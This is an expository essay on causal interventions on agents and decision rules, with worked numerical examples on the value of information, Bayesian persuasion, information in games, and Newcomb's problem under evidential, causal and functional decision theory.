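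A modeller who adds an arrow into an ordinary variable has to specify how that variable responds to its new cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that this isn't necessary for a decision, which has no mechanism until the agent chooses one.

Removing an arrow takes more care if the agent already has a rule. Mishra and colleagues describe removal as replacing the old mechanism with one that doesn't depend on the hidden variable. A gardener who used to water only in the dry season would then water on a random half of days, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.25. That may be right for a gardener who suddenly loses track of the season and has to guess. But a gardener who has time to adapt will water every day and get 5, so we have to let the agent choose again after removing the arrow.

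### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the agent's best expected utility with an observation minus its best expected utility without it:

Value of X = max E[U] over rules that can use X − max E[U] over rules that can't

For the gardener, a watered lawn is worth 10, running the sprinkler costs 5, and the chance of rain is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the wet season:

| What the gardener knows | Best rule | Expected utility |
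|---|---|---|
| Neither season nor rain | Always on | 5.0 |
| The season | On if dry, off if wet | 5.5 |
| Whether it will rain | On if it won't rain | 6.75 |
| Both | On if it won't rain | 6.75 |

Knowing the season is worth 0.5 to a gardener who knows nothing else, but it is worth nothing to one who already knows whether it will rain.

Everitt and colleagues give a test that can detect some worthless observations from the graph alone. It applies to an agent with a single decision:

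1. Add an arrow from X to the decision, if there isn't one already. X can't be downstream of the decision, because the arrow would then create a loop.
2. List the agent's other observations, along with the decision itself.
3. Look at every path between X and the utilities that the decision can affect, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A listed variable blocks any path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. A head-to-head meeting blocks the path unless the list includes that variable or something downstream of it. (Two dice are unrelated, for example, until someone learns their sum.)
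4. If every path is blocked, X has no value.

For a gardener who knows only the season, the path from season through rain to utility is open. If the gardener also observes whether it rains, rain blocks every path through it and the decision blocks the only other path, so knowing the season doesn't help the gardener decide.

An open path shows only that X has value in *some* model with the same graph. If running the sprinkler cost 1 instead of 5, the gardener would water every day in either season, and knowing the season would have no value. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based only on the graph can rule out more observations than theirs. For problems with several decisions, Carey (2024) shows in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that observations can matter in many graphs where the strongest existing test is inconclusive, but there is still no complete test.

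### Why free information can't hurt a lone agent

Free information never has negative value for an ideal agent acting alone. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's explanation that "the person is free to ignore the observation". The agent can still use every rule it could have used without the observation, so gaining rules that depend on the observation can't make its best rule worse.

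This argument assumes that the agent will choose the best option given what it learns, that its preferences won't change, and that it will update its beliefs correctly. A patient who expects to misread a medical test may be better off without it.

Wheeler adds an exception for people whose uncertainty is a range instead of a single probability. He would pay at most €10 for a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, and he wouldn't sell one for less than €90, so his probability runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose another ticket pays €100 if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Before the toss, the chance that this ticket pays is one half, whatever Germany's chances are. Once he has seen the coin, the chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A buyer who goes by the worst case would pay €50 for the ticket before seeing the coin but only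 €10 afterwards, however it lands.

### When others know what an agent can see

In games, free information can hurt even an ideal agent with precise probabilities. Wheeler takes an example from the economist Martin Osborne, which we can tell as a story about an investor and a manager. The investor either hands over some money or keeps it. The manager chooses between a fund and two ventures, one of which will succeed, each with probability one half. The investor doesn't see the manager's choice in advance. The investor's payoff comes first:

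| | Fund | Successful venture | Failed venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investor hands over the money** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Investor keeps the money** | 1, ⅔ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

A manager who doesn't know which venture will succeed can expect 1.5 from picking one if the investor hands over the money, and 0.5 if not. The fund is better in both cases, so the manager chooses it, the investor hands over the money, and both get 2.

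A manager who knows which venture will succeed does better by choosing it, whatever the investor does. An investor who is aware of this keeps the money, and both get 1. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, also considers what happens if the informed player's opponent wrongly believes that player to be uninformed:

| What the manager knows about the ventures | Investor's payoff | Manager's payoff |
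|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Which will succeed, and the investor knows this | 1 | 1 |
| Which will succeed, but the investor doesn't know this | 0 | 3 |

The information is therefore worth −1 to the manager if its arrival is a pre-policy intervention for the investor, and +1 if it is post-policy. Savage's argument holds when the investor's policy is fixed. It fails in the pre-policy case because the manager can't convince the investor that the manager will ignore the information.

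Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to comparing equilibria of two different games in this way. He argues that both situations should be part of one larger game, and proves that in that game a player who alone gets better information can't be worse off. Suppose the investor thinks the manager is informed with probability s. Handing over the money gives the investor 2(1 − s) and keeping it gives 1, so the investor hands it over if s is below one half. An informed manager gets 3 instead of 2 if the investor hands over the money, and 1 instead of ⅔ if the investor keeps it, so the manager is hurt by the investor's suspicion rather than by the information.

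This account of where the loss comes from seems right. But a manager deciding whether to attend a public briefing does face a choice between two games, and should not attend.

An outsider can exploit this. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) examines which outcomes an outsider, called a "maven", can bring about by sharing information that matters to the players. In our example, a maven who knows which venture will succeed can reduce both payoffs from 2 to 1 by telling the manager in public. The manager would pay up to 1 to prevent this.

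According to *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997), information can also help everyone, only the player who gets it, or only the other player. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, information can't hurt the player who receives it as long as the players start with the same beliefs. *Positive value of information in games* (2003), by the same researchers, describes another class of games, in which one outcome is best for everybody and all players benefit from more information.

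These safe cases depend on restricting the game. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove that almost any game allows some small change that gives a player more information and a lower payoff, unless the analyst limits which changes count. In one of their examples, a player who moves second is worse off for seeing the first move. In the lawn game, the neighbour gets 10 in the equilibrium where only the gardener waters. If the neighbour can see whether the gardener has watered, the gardener can leave the lawn dry and rely on the neighbour to water it, and the neighbour then gets 5.

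People seem to understand that turning down information can make another player more cooperative. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two games and let each participant choose whether to learn, for free, which one they were playing. The other player heard about this choice before the game began. Participants recognised this effect, and their choices were in line with what the theory predicts for rational players.

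### The prosecutor and the judge

Somebody can also redesign a channel instead of opening or closing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

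The prosecutor chooses an investigation, for example by deciding which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly. A fully accurate investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases, but the prosecutor can do better with one that is deliberately imprecise:

1. Let the investigation report "guilty" for every guilty defendant, since missing one would only lose convictions.
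2. Let it also report "guilty" for a share x of innocent defendants.
3. After a report of "guilty", the probability of guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).
4. This is at least 0.5 if 0.7x is at most 0.3, so the largest x that still leads to a conviction is 3/7.
5. The judge then convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 0.6. The judge's belief in guilt after the report must average out to the 0.3 she started with. If she convicts with probability c, and only when her belief is at least 0.5, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3. The same reasoning gives a maximum conviction rate of 2μ for any starting probability of guilt μ below one half.

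The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her decisions are rational, because a report of "guilty" leaves the two verdicts equally good. But the information has no value to her. She reaches the right verdict in 0.3 + 0.4 = 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

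Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows which investigation took place. We can compare this with a judge who trusts a fully accurate investigation, and so convicts whenever the report says "guilty", while somebody secretly replaces it with another:

| Share of innocent defendants reported as guilty | Convictions if the judge knows | Convictions if she thinks the investigation is accurate |
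|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 3/7 | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 0% | 65% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the report is always "guilty". A judge who doesn't know this convicts every time and is wrong in 70% of cases. A judge who does know learns nothing from the report and never convicts. She could still choose a different verdict for each possible report, but no rule she chose would now treat guilty and innocent defendants differently.

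The prosecutor's best investigation is also fragile, because it only just persuades the judge to convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, although the judge does. If the prosecutor assumes 0.3 and the true prior is 0.29, a report of "guilty" raises the probability of guilt only to about 0.49, and the judge acquits everyone. A careful prosecutor would therefore choose a somewhat more accurate investigation.

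The judge may not benefit from looking into the case herself beforehand. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, shows that in some games where one player sends messages to another, the receiver's own research can leave her worse off because the sender may respond by communicating less.

### Hiding a degree from the firm

Closing a channel can also change which agents have a reason to consider each other's policies. In the job market example, the firm's best hiring rule depends on the worker's rule because the firm has to infer temperament from a degree. Mishra and colleagues show that hiding degrees from the firm removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule in the mechanised graph, which they call a side effect of the intervention.

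With equal numbers of hard and lazy workers, a firm that can't see degrees hires everyone. Workers then have no reason to go to university, so their expected utility is 5. When the firm could see degrees, it could be 5, 4 or 3.5. The firm's expected utility is 0.5 in all these cases. But if only 30% of workers are hard-working, the firm hires nobody when it can't see degrees. The workers' expected utility is then 0, compared with 0.3 in the equilibrium where the firm hired 40% of applicants with degrees.

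Somebody may want to hide a variable without this side effect. Mishra and colleagues give a condition for this, which they call incentive invariance. It uses the paths in the graph that can make a mechanism matter to an agent's choice of rule. For every mechanism and every decision rule:

- if at least one such path existed before the intervention, at least one must exist afterwards
- if none existed before, none may exist afterwards

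The first part is not met when degrees are hidden, because every path from the worker's rule to the firm's rule depends on the firm seeing the degree. Suppose a degree also makes workers more productive, so that the graph has an arrow from the degree to the firm's utility. The firm then has a reason to care how many workers get a degree even if it can't see who has one, so hiding degrees no longer removes the arrow between the two rules.

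The condition preserves only the pattern of who might care about what. Behavior may still change, since the firm may hire different people when it can't see their degrees.

### Ways around a closed channel

Publicly closing or redesigning a channel works only if the other agents believe it has happened. The manager wants the investor to believe that the manager doesn't know which venture will succeed. But a manager who promises not to look can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by looking in secret. The investor will hand over the money only if they think the chance that the manager will look is below one half.

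*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies similar doubts about official reports. In one example, a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether a political leader dictated it. If the judge similarly thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody changed the report to "guilty" regardless of the evidence, the prosecutor can compensate with a more accurate investigation, which wrongly reports 2/7 of innocent defendants as guilty instead of 3/7. Including tampering, 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7 of innocent defendants are reported as guilty, so the judge still convicts in 60% of cases. But if the chance of tampering is above 3/7, even a perfectly accurate investigation can't persuade her to convict.

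An agent may also infer the hidden value from something else. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program isn't given an applicant's race, but it is given their high school. In the model, race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their education and so their grades. The program's best predictions therefore depend indirectly on race, although giving it an applicant's race as well wouldn't make them more accurate.

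If the university also hides the school, the predictions stop depending on race. But race now has positive value of information, so the program would use it if it had access. Everitt and colleagues warn that the program can gain this access through unexpected correlations between race and its remaining inputs. An employer who deletes names from applications has the same problem if other details still suggest an applicant's race.

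Finally, an agent may pay to learn what has been hidden. A gardener who can't see the season would pay up to 0.5 to learn it. If a calendar costs less than that, the gardener will buy one, and hiding the season won't change the watering. The manager would pay up to 1 for a secret tip about the ventures, but wouldn't accept a public one even for free.

*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which a player can buy a chance of learning the opponent's move. In one of them, a small chance helps the buyer. But if information is so cheap that the buyer would buy a lot of it, the opponent switches to a safer strategy to avoid being exploited, and the buyer gets a lower payoff than if the information had cost more.

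## Setting the action or the decision rule in Newcomb's problem

In most of the examples so far, somebody other than the agent has intervened. But an agent making a decision also has to work out what would happen if it chose each option. It could do this by treating each option as a do-intervention on its own decision. A gardener who knows the season would reach the same decision this way as by conditioning on each option. The two methods can lead to different decisions if somebody has predicted the choice, as in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

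An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Its past predictions were right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

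### Three ways to calculate

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents Newcomb's problem as a mechanised graph. The agent's decision rule has an arrow to its decision and another to the predictor's mechanism, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it has examined. The decision and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff, but neither has an arrow to the other.

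Evidential decision theory tells the agent to condition on each act. Taking one box is evidence that the agent has a one-boxing rule, and therefore that the box is full. The expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box, and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 for taking both.

In causal decision theory, the agent applies the do-operator to the act. This cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act no longer carries information about the prediction. The opaque box is then full with the same probability p whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

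The agent could also apply the do-operator to its decision rule. Changing the rule changes both the act and the prediction, so the payoffs are the same as for conditioning:

| Calculation | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| do(act) | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| do(decision rule) | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave as millionaires, while two-boxers rarely do. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that everyone who took one box left $1,000 behind. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

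The disagreement arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability R, conditioning favours taking one box when 1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), or R > 0.5005.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of this debate is misplaced. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains their proposal, both sides can calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities, and they differ only on whether to condition on "I take one box" or on "I intervene to make myself take one box". The two settings of Pearl's node F, "idle" and "do(x)", express the same difference. An agent should take both boxes if it believes it is intervening, and only one if it believes its choice will come about in the usual way.

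Others have built causal decision theory on this idea. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends Glymour and Meek's analysis with graphical causal models. In *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Stern seeks a theory in which correlations between an agent's act and things the agent can't cause don't affect the choice. Ordinary people may reason similarly. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman report experiments in which participants based their choices on a scenario's causal structure.

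But people could be wrong to think of their choices as interventions. An intervention has to be independent of the variable's usual causes. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, a paper on causal reasoning in language models, Chang and Geng (2026) note that this condition fails if the action runs through the same process that the agent is reasoning about. The agent in Newcomb's problem seems to be in that position. The usual cause of its decision is its own way of thinking, which the predictor has studied and which still shapes the decision when the agent makes it. How free the choice is doesn't affect whether it counts as an intervention, just as it didn't for the experimenter who set the barometer needle.

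*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises a more general difficulty. In an accurate description of the world, an agent's action arises from transistors or neurons and isn't a basic entity that something outside physics could set. Suppose a computer may overheat, and choosing some options takes more computation than choosing others. A model that represents the action as a single node with no causes could leave out the heat produced by that computation.

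Stern's *Decision and Intervention* takes a middle position. Depending on how we fill in the details of Newcomb's problem, the agent should sometimes think it can't intervene, and sometimes be unsure whether it is intervening. Even a small doubt could change the agent's choice. If an agent simply weighted the two calculations by its confidence, it would compare a gain of $1,000 from two-boxing if it is intervening with a loss of $979,000 if it isn't. It would then take one box unless it was about 99.9% sure it was intervening.

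Schwarz's blog post *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions* gives a reason to distrust such calculations. In the technical sense, an intervention on a choice could be a random electrical fluctuation in the brain that makes the choice independent of whatever the predictor saw. The agent cannot control such fluctuations, so the payoff if one makes it take both boxes is not the value of anything the agent can do.

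A causal decision theorist could answer that the agent need not believe it is intervening. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the hypothetical situations in an agent's calculations to notes on scratch paper, which help it decide without being beliefs about the world. This removes the problem of choices from outside the causal order, but the agent can then no longer justify do(act) by saying that its choice really is an intervention. It needs another reason, such as that an act should get credit only for what it causes.

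Even when the agent's choice is an intervention, one-boxing can have the higher expected payoff. Stern (2024), in *The Chances of Choices*, discusses agents with "exotic" evidence, which can make an intervention informative about things it doesn't cause. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a coin that nobody could predict, and the opaque box is full with probability one half. A reliable fortune-teller then assures the agent that it won't leave with nothing. If the coin toss selects one box, that box must be full, and the agent will get $1,000,000. If the toss selects both, the opaque box is still full with probability one half, and the agent can expect $501,000. The toss doesn't affect what is in the box, but given the fortune-teller's assurance, its outcome is evidence about the contents. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern proposes a different way of updating on such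 evidence to preserve the causal answer.

### When conditioning gives the causal answer

Evidential and causal decision theory agree if the agent knows enough about why it acts as it does. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), it is enough that the agent conditions on its action and the full state of the world, and that nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. The hospital's records met a similar condition once they included severity. To meet the condition in Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to know what about itself led to both the prediction and the choice.

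Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asked a contestant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is probably empty. Taking only the opaque box would give her no further evidence about its contents, so she should take both boxes under either causal or evidential decision theory.

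In another of his examples, all agents choose with a randomising device whose output the predictor can't foresee. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the rest do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart and predicts the more likely act for each, so it is right 80% of the time.

| What the agent conditions on | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Its act and the predictor's 80% accuracy | $800,000 | $201,000 |
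| Its act and the fact that it chose 0.8 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Its act and the fact that it chose 0.2 | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent that ignores its own probability of one-boxing thinks taking one box is much better. Once it takes that probability into account, it knows what is in the box, and taking both is better by $1,000.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with the tickle defence. He argued that agents with enough insight into their own motives usually learn nothing more about the background causes from their acts. An evidential agent with that insight therefore takes both boxes too.

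But the defence changes the problem if the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent doesn't. Neal counts a situation as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows while deliberating affects how likely the prediction is to be right, given the act. He argues that a moderately accurate predictor could meet this condition by sorting people into categories and using records of how others in each category chose. In such cases he advises taking both boxes, since the agent's choice can't change the category it was in.

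### When both boxes are transparent

In another version, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*.

The last condition keeps the problem consistent. If the predictor simply had to foresee what the agent would do, an agent could prove it wrong every time by one-boxing only when the box was empty. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four deterministic rules have these expected payoffs:

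| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

An agent that sees the million and conditions on it compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both. An agent following either evidential or causal decision theory therefore takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents usually find the box empty. (One sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' text says that causal decision theory one-boxes here, but their table correctly lists it as two-boxing.)

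An agent that follows the best rule in the table takes one box even when it can see the million. To reach this result, it must evaluate rules instead of acts and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it compared the rules while taking the full box as given, it would again be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it chooses a rule without first updating on its observations.

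One argument for being updateless is that evidential and causal agents would both bind themselves to this rule before the prediction if they could, like the leader in the commitment game. An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold. If it couldn't see inside the box, it would take only that box and expect $990,000, but if it could see inside, it would take both boxes and expect only $11,000.

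Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a problem with the same structure, where many people favour keeping to the rule. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy and leaves behind anyone who doesn't intend to pay. A passenger who has reached the city gains nothing more by paying, but someone who reasons this way doesn't intend to pay, and so will probably be left in the desert.

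Following the best rule can be very expensive for an agent that has bad luck. In another of their examples, a blackmailer sends a threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A rule of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a rule of paying costs $1,000, so an updateless agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving a threat, when it knows the blackmailer has made a mistake and refusing will cost it $1,000,000. Whether this is rational seems to depend on whether we judge the rule before the prediction or the act after it.

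### Playing against a copy

A decision rule can also be correlated with something it doesn't physically influence. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two programs with identical code run in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

If the twin cooperates with probability p regardless of what the agent does, cooperating has an expected value of 1,000,000p and defecting has an expected value of 1,000,000p + 1,000. These are the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because its expected value is higher. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a program's cooperation shows that its twin cooperates too.

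In this problem, applying the do-operator to the decision rule doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on what it means to change the rule. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs:

- **Physical dependence.** The shared source code is a common cause of the two programs' decision rules. An intervention on one program's rule cuts the arrow from the code and leaves the twin as it was, so defecting is better.
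- **Logical dependence.** The intervention changes what this code does wherever anyone runs it. The twin's rule changes as well, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

Soares and Fallenstein explain both interventions in terms of what a programmer should do. A programmer who can alter one program *after* somebody has copied it should make it defect, while one who writes the code *before* anyone copies it should make it cooperate. Both recommendations follow from causal decision theory. The dispute is about which programmer a running copy should imitate when it decides for itself.

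Whether to evaluate acts or rules is therefore a separate question from whether to count logical effects. MacDermott and colleagues combine the possible answers into six theories:

| What the agent evaluates | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act as evidence (evidential decision theory) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Physical effects of its act (causal decision theory) | Both | Both | Defect |
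| Logical effects of its act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Its rule as evidence | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Physical effects of its rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Logical effects of its rule (functional decision theory) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents who follow any theory that evaluates acts take both boxes, and agents who follow any theory that evaluates rules take one. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, only agents who consider just physical effects defect.

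### Functional decision theory

In Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. It would be strange to imagine the sum having a different answer that only one calculator showed.

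Let P stand for the agent's beliefs, G for its graph and x for what it has observed. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

where FDT(P, G, x) is a node for the function's output. This node has arrows to everything that depends on the output, including the agent's own act and any accurate prediction of it. The agent does not condition on x. Instead, x determines which node it intervenes on. An agent that sees a full box sets the function's output for "full", and the predictor's decision to fill the box depends on that output.

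The theory doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Yudkowsky and Soares first illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. They then recommend abandoning the example because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so smoking and cancer wouldn't be correlated.

Their blackmail letter is a clearer test. A house may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer finds out whether the house has termites and perfectly predicts whether the owner would pay if a letter asked for $1,000. The blackmailer sends the letter in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner would pay, or there are termites and the owner would refuse.

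For an owner who receives the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites. An evidential agent therefore pays, expecting to lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. But if 1% of houses have termites, owners who would pay lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average, while owners who would refuse lose $10,000. Causal decision theory recommends refusing because paying has no effect on the termites. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, because a different output from the agent's decision procedure would change whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

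An updateless evidential agent also refuses, because it chooses the rule associated with the smaller loss before taking the letter into account, so an agent can refuse without reasoning about logical effects. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory, which is simpler than functional decision theory, is probably an adequate substitute for it, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

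Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against do(act) using a case that doesn't depend on a predictor who rewards one kind of person. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to him, but Death predicts everyone perfectly and will be in whichever city the man chooses.

When the man uses do(act) to compare staying with fleeing, the option he doesn't expect to choose looks better. The two look equally good when he thinks he will stay with probability 0.5005. He then thinks Death will be in Damascus with the same probability and calculates as if Death's location didn't depend on his choice, so each option seems to be worth $499,500.

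Somebody now offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Choosing by the coin is also worth $499,500, so he turns it down. Yet the coin would raise his chance of survival from zero to one half. A causal decision theorist can't blame this result on a predictor who favours irrational people, because Death treats everyone alike.

### Whether an agent can still set its rule

The predictor examines the agent before the agent chooses. If the decision rule is a state of the agent's brain at the time of the examination, the agent can't change that rule when choosing. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept that do(rule) gives an expected $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and still deny that these figures are relevant to the choice.

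They would be relevant to someone who can act earlier. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policymaker who could teach a whole population to follow one decision theory. The graph has a node for the theory, with an arrow to the act and possibly another to the prediction. The average payoff is

$1,000 × P(taking both boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(predicted to take one)

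If the decision theory people are taught doesn't affect the prediction, they get $1,000 more on average with causal decision theory than with an evidential theory that makes them one-box. But if teaching them the evidential theory raises the probability of a one-box prediction by more than one in a thousand, they do better with that theory. Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory when people's models are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the theory may also affect payoffs through the prediction.

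Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their agent isn't trying to change the past. It imagines a different output for a function, and a function's output doesn't change over time. If the agent were to take both boxes, a competent predictor would have foreseen it. This makes the agent's reasoning consistent, but it doesn't show that the agent has any influence over the box's contents. The two sides disagree about whether a rational choice requires such influence.

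Wolfgang Spohn has argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. Neal, who disagrees, reads Spohn's 2012 paper as placing the decision before the prediction, even if the agent has never thought about the problem. On this reading, thinking about it later only reveals a view the agent already held. The decision is then a common cause of the prediction and the act, so an ordinary do-intervention on the decision favours taking one box.

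Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and end up with a different one. A defender of Spohn could answer that a good predictor would foresee this too, but that would only show that earlier facts about the agent determine what it concludes, not that its conclusion causes the prediction. Spohn's argument seems to work only if "the decision" refers to those earlier facts, which the agent no longer controls when it thinks about the boxes.

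Neal has his own causal argument for one-boxing, which applies only to nearly perfect predictors. He thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and wants the original to get the money. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is the original, taking both boxes gains $1,000. Applying the do-operator to the act then favours one box by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, without any surgery on rules or logical facts. But this argument would not persuade someone who is sure that simulations aren't conscious, or who thinks the predictor could make its prediction without a simulation.

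### Finding out by experiment

An experimenter could measure the effects of acts and of rules separately. Suppose 40% of participants are disposed to take one box. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the experimenter tosses a coin for each participant and tells them what to take. The opaque box is full with probability 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.402:

| Experiment | Average with one box | Average with both |
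|---|---|---|
| Assign acts, and the predictor can't foresee the coin | $402,000 | $403,000 |
| Assign acts, and the predictor foresees the result with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assign decision rules before the predictor examines anyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the experimenter has to act from outside the system, so that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. If it can, whatever lets it foresee them connects the coin toss to the payoff by a route that bypasses the act, so the experiment doesn't measure do(act).

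Participants who randomise for themselves could cause the same problem. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person may not know whether the sum is even until they work it out, but a predictor who simulated their thoughts would know.

These experiments can establish what follows from assigning an act or a rule, but not which of the two figures an agent should use when choosing. It is also unclear what experiment would measure logical effects. An experimenter can change the code before copying it, but that is a physical intervention on a common cause. Nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input, just as nobody can make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159.

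Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no definition of what it means to suppose that a logical fact were different. They assume the agent already has a graph of what depends on what, and they apply Pearl's do-operator to it. They consider the gap technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

This comparison is only partly apt. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false wants to know what follows, and if the conjecture is true, a contradiction may follow. The agent, however, needs to know which facts to change and which to keep. The do-operator settles this for physical mechanisms by keeping all but one of them, but mathematics has no agreed equivalent.

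The answer seems obvious for exact copies, because they run the same function, but much less so for a twin that runs different code and has made the same choice as the agent in 90% of past games. The match could reflect shared reasoning, in which case the twin's choice would be different if the agent's output were. It could also be a coincidence, like two calculators having the same colour. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover such logical effects from observation and experiment.

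## Whether the do-operator on a larger graph is enough

Functional decision theory applies Pearl's operator to a node that most causal graphs don't have, the output of the agent's decision function. The same approach works for the other interventions on agents. If the do-operator can't express an intervention on the original graph, the modeller can usually add a node and apply the operator there. So perhaps we need larger graphs rather than new kinds of intervention.

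### Three added nodes

To change a policy, we add a node for the decision rule. The gardener's graph then contains season → sprinkler ← rule, along with season → rain. The sprinkler's mechanism is now to do whatever the rule prescribes for the season. For any rule r:

P(season, rain, sprinkler | do(rule = r)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × r(sprinkler | season)

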